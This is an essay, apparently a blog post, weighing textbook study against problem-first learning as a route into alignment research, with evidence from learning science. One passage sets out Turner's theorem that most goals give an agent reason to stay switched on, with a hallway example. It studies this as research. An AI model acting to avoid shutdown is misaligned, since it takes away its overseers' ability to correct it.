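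It's not clear that three passes were a good use of Turner's time. He spent only 30–50% of the time he set aside for model theory actually studying, compared with his usual 80% or so, and he stopped a little less than halfway through the book. He found the logic textbook he read next "a cakewalk". He thought the struggle had been an efficient way to learn both subjects, but he wouldn't wish it on others. One commenter argued that when material is hard, you take longer to learn it, understand it less fluently, and forget it faster. This is also the best argument for Turner's advice to read easier books first.

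### What experiments say about spacing

Most of the research here uses meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. The results come as an effect size, usually g or d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.28, the average student in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 61% of the other group.

Murray and colleagues analyzed 27 studies of spacing in mathematics, which compared students who spread their practice over several sessions with students who did the same amount at once. The effect of spacing was 0.43 when researchers taught a single skill in isolation and 0.24 within real courses, though the difference was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the course results came from universities, so this evidence is closer than most to the situation of an adult studying a textbook.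 But the material was largely algebra, arithmetic, calculus and statistics, and the final tests came at most about six weeks after the last practice, so the results don't show how well spacing helps people remember a proof-based course after a year.

The effect looks larger across all subjects. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) found an effect of 0.54 in 22 reports with more than 3,000 learners. The effect tended to be larger for older students and longer delays, which is encouraging for self-taught adults, but there were too few studies to test this properly. The paper also cites research suggesting that the best gap between study sessions is 10–20% of the time you want to remember something, so you would wait five to ten weeks to remember it for a year.

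Spacing may not always help. In *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (2025), an experiment with 61 primary school pupils, spacing improved problem solving only for those who did moderately well in the first practice session. This fits Turner's rule of making cards only for what he already understands, though results from primary school pupils may not carry over to functional analysis.

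There is little evidence that testing yourself works better than rereading in mathematics. Murray and colleagues found only seven studies, with an average effect of 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44. In other subjects the effect is around 0.5, so I suspect it's real in mathematics too and there are just too few studies to show it clearly.

The research above didn't test Anki. The nearest evidence is *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance*, which covers 21 studies of medical students. Students who used these methods did better, but none of the studies had a low risk of bias. Students who choose to make flashcards are probably also more motivated, and the observational studies can't separate the effect of the flashcards from the effect of motivation.

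The spaced practice in the mathematics experiments was mostly ordinary problems. You can do this without software by leaving half of each chapter's exercises for a month later. I recommend this to anyone who, like the LessWrong reviewer, can't keep up a flashcard habit. It also gives you practice choosing a method without a chapter heading to give it away, as Turner had to do in his interview.

### Does writing it up help?

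Soares's text file is an example of what psychologists call self-explanation, which means making inferences that go beyond what the text states. Copying or rewording the text doesn't count. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), from a German service that summarizes education research for teachers, reports the results of a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Prompting people to explain things to themselves had an effect size of 0.79 when they were studying a text and 0.48 when they were solving problems.

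In mathematics alone the effects are smaller, and they change over time. On the day of the lesson, the pooled effect of such prompts is 0.28 for carrying out procedures, 0.33 for understanding concepts, and 0.46 for adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem. Only nine experiments tested people again after a week to a month. By then the effect on adapting procedures was still 0.32, but the effect on concepts was about zero (−0.05). This looks a bit like Turner's experience of keeping the skill and losing the content. Nine experiments are not many, but they suggest that explaining a chapter well once won't make you remember its definitions.

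Writing seems to help school pupils learn a little. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments in grades 1 to 12 and found an effect size of 0.30. For mathematics it was 0.32, from 21 studies, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023). These pupils wrote in lessons with a teacher, so the result may not apply to an adult writing a blog post.

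Writing a textbook post is also a kind of teaching, and the benefits of teaching look smaller still. *Learning by creating teaching materials* discusses Ribosa and Duran's meta-analysis of 23 studies in which students made materials for others to learn from. The effect size was 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.31, compared with normal teaching or alternatives such as restudying. The article criticizes how Ribosa and Duran chose their studies and urges great caution about the number. *Do active learning techniques promote higher academic performance* describes an online anatomy course in which graduate students scored higher on the topics they had taught than on those a classmate had taught them, but their overall exam results were about the same as the control group's. Teaching a topic may therefore help mainly with that topic, which is a reason to write about the chapters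 you most want to remember.

Most of the learning probably comes from working out the explanation. You can do that as well in a private text file as in a public post, though nobody will correct the private file.

### AI tutors

A chatbot can now do much of what Soares wanted from a study partner. It will find a symbol you misread in seconds, and nobody feels dumb asking it. It will also do the whole exercise if you let it, which seems to matter a lot for how much you remember.

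The clearest experiment I know of is by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot. Another used a tutor version that had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. A third had only their books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the third group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the third group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the third group.

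Many students in the first group had asked for answers. Hints avoided the harm and greatly improved students' practice work, but didn't produce a gain on the exam. A current model might well teach better than GPT-4, but it would also be better at doing the exercises for you. The students were teenagers in supervised sessions. An adult who has chosen to study linear algebra has less reason to cheat, though the temptation is probably similar late at night, after several exercises.

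Research on generative AI in mathematics learning is moving quickly. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a meta-analysis of this research with ongoing updates planned. Its first version covers studies found up to December 1, 2025.

For now, I'd try each problem alone first, as Turner did before he looked for a hint, and then ask the AI to point to the first wrong step in my attempt without fixing it. If it gives me the whole proof, I'd put the exercise back on the list and do it again next month without help.

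## Whether textbook study is a good way into alignment research

### The case for studying widely

John Wentworth's *Study Guide*, written for students who want to do theoretical alignment research like his, gives the most developed argument for reading many textbooks. Wentworth considers alignment a problem nobody understands yet. If the field's existing tools were good enough, people would understand it by now, so some of the right tools must come from other fields, and nobody knows which. A first course in a subject teaches you what questions the subject can answer and what to look up later. Each further course in the same subject adds less, so he recommends taking many first courses.

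To stop this from becoming aimless, Wentworth tells students to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. This gives them practice in using an idea outside the field where they learned it, which few courses teach. It also weeds out subjects that sound completely general but rarely help with anything, which he thinks is true of a lot of high-level mathematics.

In one of his suggested exercises, which looks very different from Axler's, any number of economists meet in a bar to trade. Each has brought some goods and has a utility function, and the student has to compute who ends up with what. Suppose there are two economists, one with 3 apples and the other with 1 loaf of bread, and each spends half their wealth on apples and half on bread. If an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs p, their total wealth is 3 + p. They spend half of that on apples, so exactly 3 apples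 are sold when (3 + p)/2 = 3, which gives p = 3. Each economist then has wealth 3 and leaves with one and a half apples and half a loaf. The general problem is much harder, and students have to decide what to assume about the economists before they can prove anything.

Turner worked through two volumes of analysis, then topology and functional analysis. Wentworth would not have chosen these books. He considers the core analysis courses mostly useless except for teaching proofs, and would rather students take mechanics, differential equations, convex optimization, economics and biology. He warns that his advice is only for people who find a normal course load easy. Even so, he needed three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra, plus two more courses on linear systems.

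Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who recommended fixed point theorems, defends MIRI's old reading list more narrowly. He thinks it suits people who want to understand how minds work from the ground up, and who would still want to if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. He says anyone planning to study mathematics for two years and then ask MIRI for a job should first discuss the plan with someone who works there. Garrabrant had read almost none of the books on the list himself, so agent foundations research doesn't require those books, though it may well require the mathematics in them.

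### The case for starting with a problem

The alternative is backchaining, which means starting from a research problem and learning only what it requires. In the forum thread *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, Thomas Kwa recommends something close to this after about a year of preparing for alignment work. He would learn the obvious prerequisites, which for him were linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, and pick up everything else as he needed it. He wants newcomers to pose and solve small problems early so they can tell whether they are making progress.

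Kwa thinks Wentworth's guide involves too much background study before people work on the problem itself. Suppose you want an AI to be conservative, meaning cautious about drastic actions. Someone has to decide exactly what that means, whether it is the property you want, and whether a formal definition captures it. Kwa calls this work philosophy. He expects people who have studied probability and economics but never attempted this step to prove useless theorems.

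Another answer in the thread, by CharlesRW, leans toward studying first. If you learn a concept only through your own problem, you may base your understanding on an unusual example. Someone who meets eigenvectors only in statistics, where the matrices are usually symmetric, could easily conclude that eigenvectors for different eigenvalues are always perpendicular. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) is a counterexample, since its eigenvectors point along (1, 0) and (1, 1).

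Kwa and CharlesRW would both have a newcomer learn linear algebra and probability first, so they mostly disagree about what comes next. Kwa's advice seems better for a subject like model theory, which few first projects need.

Another objection to long study plans is that there may not be enough time for them. Learning an area of mathematics well enough to do original work in it can easily take five years, and some people in the field think that dangerous AI is only a year or two away. Jeremy Gillen, a working researcher, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying the race toward it is generally a higher priority. This is a serious objection to a two-year plan, but it matters much less for something like the four months Soares spent on the course list.

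In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner lists "catching up" to other thinkers as a mistake. He had wanted to know as much as Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and felt he was in debt until he did. A list of prerequisites also comforted him because it always gave him a clear next step. When Daniel Filan suggested in 2019 that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem, Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He now calls this a rationalization. He also kept to problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they were important to alignment.

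One commenter, who loves science and often uses analogies from it, felt bad about contributing to this sort of pressure and guessed that studying applied mathematics and computer science would have been a better use of the time. When the commenter tells Christiano about one of these analogies, he usually already knows the same fact from mathematics or computer science. This is an argument against trying to know everything, and if anything it favors studying the more relevant mathematics.

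Another commenter thought Turner was being too hard on himself and was describing the normal way a student becomes a researcher. When beginners find a paper confusing, they have usually misunderstood it, and learning what productive people know is a decent way to find out what is useful. This is a good defense of Turner's first year, but it doesn't really excuse turning down Filan's exercise, which he could have attempted without knowing any topology.

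Turner is still proud of having learned a lot of mathematics, and he used real analysis regularly in his research. He mostly regrets his reasons for studying and what he put off in the meantime.

### Evidence from people who did it

Soares and Turner both became alignment researchers, but they had advantages besides textbook study and might have succeeded with half as many books. Soares had won mathematics competitions and already had two degrees. Turner had been a PhD student since 2016 and found a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety.

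People for whom it didn't work are also much harder to find. Someone who gives up on Halmos in chapter 4 is unlikely to post about it, and a series that stops after three books looks the same whether the writer got a job or lost interest. Without knowing how many people started, you can't estimate a success rate. Advice on entering the field has a similar bias. Wentworth observes that alignment researchers recommend wildly different paths, usually ones that resemble their own.

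Turner's research is better evidence of what the mathematics was good for. Between 2019 and 2022 he worked on proving that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. His TurnTrout website gives the central definition:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a randomly chosen reward function. V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with each reward multiplied by γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step the agent has to wait for it. E means the average over the random choice of R.

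Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway leading to three rooms, each of which it can never leave. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In this example, the formula reduces to the average reward of the best place the agent can end up. That average is 1/2 for the off state, which has only one outcome, and 3/4 for the hallway, because the largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, staying on is better for three quarters of reward functions, because switching off is optimal only when the off state has the highest reward of the four possible endpoints.

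Turner proved much more general results of this kind, and his thesis has 281 theorems. He feels that he used the mathematics he had learned effectively, so in this sense the textbooks worked. But in October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the main paper. He objected to its treatment of reward as the agent's goal, not to its proofs, because he no longer thinks that training an AI with rewards makes it pursue reward. Theorems about agents that maximize reward perfectly may therefore mislead people about the agents that training produces.

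AI had also developed differently from what Turner expected in 2018–2021, learning from language instead of taking a longer route through robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated games. He switched to experiments at the end of 2022, and by November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

### What newcomers need now

One technique Turner worked on after the switch is now a beginner's exercise in Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), a guide to studying what happens inside neural networks. The reader gives a small language model 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and records its activations, the lists of numbers it computes along the way. Subtracting the average activation for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a "steering vector". The reader adds this vector to the model's activations while it writes, and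 checks whether the output gets happier. The mathematics is averaging and adding vectors, which you can do after the first chapter of Axler.

Nanda allows at most a month for the basics, which include programming a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models). He follows this with two to four weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, and then longer ones. He warns against the academic habit of reading papers for months before writing any code. In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith suggested *Linear Algebra Done Right*, with the video series 3Blue1Brown as an alternative, but they also wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need.

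The student who spent three months on Axler could have finished Nanda's basics and several small projects in that time. Projects also count for more in applications. Nanda mentors in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and he says many people who are completely new to the area try a small project over a weekend for their application. Coding agents have improved a lot since his guide came out in September 2025, so the programming probably takes less time now.

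Theoretical work requires far more mathematics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends the ARENA curriculum for engineering and the Iliad Intensive for theory. The Intensive is a month-long, full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Several years of mathematics would be hard to fit into a month, so students presumably need to know most of it already. For a first research project, the paper suggests a mentoring program such as MATS or SPAR.

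There is more money for theory than when Soares wrote his guide, but that hasn't created many jobs for beginners. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to combine alignment theory with experiments, has a grant of up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to take people who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them, because other organizations are also short of experienced researchers.

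Gillen's team at Resolution, which includes Garrabrant, is continuing MIRI's agent foundations research, so the kind of work the old course list was meant for still exists. The team is recruiting experienced researchers first and plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. MIRI once described reading its guide and then attending workshops as perhaps the shortest path to a job there. Those workshops have stopped, and someone who has just finished a reading list now needs to find a mentor elsewhere.

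They will also be competing with professional mathematicians. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a mathematician leaving academia for AI safety reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. Another new employer is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose launch Hemmadi reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal in July.

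### What changes when AI can prove the theorems

Many mathematicians are looking for something else to do because AI systems now prove major open conjectures. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes amateurs asking a chatbot for a career-defining theorem and getting it. Its author mainly wanted to reach colleagues who were joining AI companies without having thought about whether AI could kill everyone. Commenters also discussed whether these mathematicians could work on alignment, and some doubted that there were suitable problems to give them.

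One commenter argued that many agent foundations problems are either ill-defined or intractable. "Counterlogicals", for example, are supposed to describe what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Soares's toy agent needs them to consider what would happen if it output Three. Before anyone can prove a theorem about them, someone has to say what properties they should have, and the commenter thinks this requires progress in philosophy. A working mathematician in the thread agreed with the overall assessment.

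When a problem has a neat mathematical answer, you still need to decide what the answer is useful for. *AI safety for mathematicians* (alkjash, 2026) gives an example from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C is provable, each program can find the proof it needs, so both cooperate and C is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. So C is provable, and both programs cooperate, assuming they have unlimited time to search for proofs.

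A current AI model can write out this proof, and a proof checker can confirm it. But language models don't normally search for proofs about one another before they act, so it's unclear how well the result applies to them. Whoever uses the theorem has to judge this, and rechecking the proof won't help. Turner's theorems had the same problem. He proved them correctly and only later came to doubt their assumptions about reward.

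This weakens the case for textbook study, because textbook exercises mostly train the skill that AI now has. The textbook's author has already chosen the definitions, stated the theorem and put it in the chapter with the right tools. Resolution argues that research also takes judgment about which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. At its launch, it said that AI had less of this judgment than the best human researchers, who get it from long experience and intensive mentoring. Studying twelve more textbooks is a poor substitute for that experience and mentoring.

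People disagree about whether mathematicians have the judgment that alignment needs. alkjash thinks nobody has better taste than mathematicians in choosing questions and formal definitions. tsvibt, who had worked on the problem for about a decade when he wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, is much more pessimistic. He thinks that researchers who discuss only neat mathematical or empirical things are searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answers are likely to be, and that nobody can get the necessary understanding from books. Turner's experience supports some of this pessimism. His definition of power is good by mathematical standards, since it is elegant and leads to good theorems, but he couldn't tell from that whether it described real AI systems.

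AI is also starting to suggest the problems. While writing *Math for AI safety*, one of its authors used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems, which are now in a public collection. Newcomers no longer have to wait for an established researcher to state a problem, but they still have to work out which problems are worth solving.

Mathematicians still want people to learn mathematics. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of a technology. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends prioritizing student training and using formal proofs to supplement existing practice. The mathematicians are probably right that someone has to understand the results, though they have an obvious interest in saying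 so. You can't tell that a theorem about power treats reward as a goal unless you can read its definitions, and doing exercises is still the most reliable way to learn to do that.

It makes sense to change how you study. One commenter who enjoys mathematics considered it good training for alignment research, but wouldn't spend most of the training time on it. Wentworth's habit of trying each new tool on a hard problem now looks more valuable than doing nearly all of Axler's 561 exercises. A student could do enough exercises to write proofs without help, then try to formalize one of their own problems and ask an AI what follows from the definitions. If the answer is obviously wrong about the real situation, the student can look for the assumption that caused the error, practice that textbook exercises rarely give.
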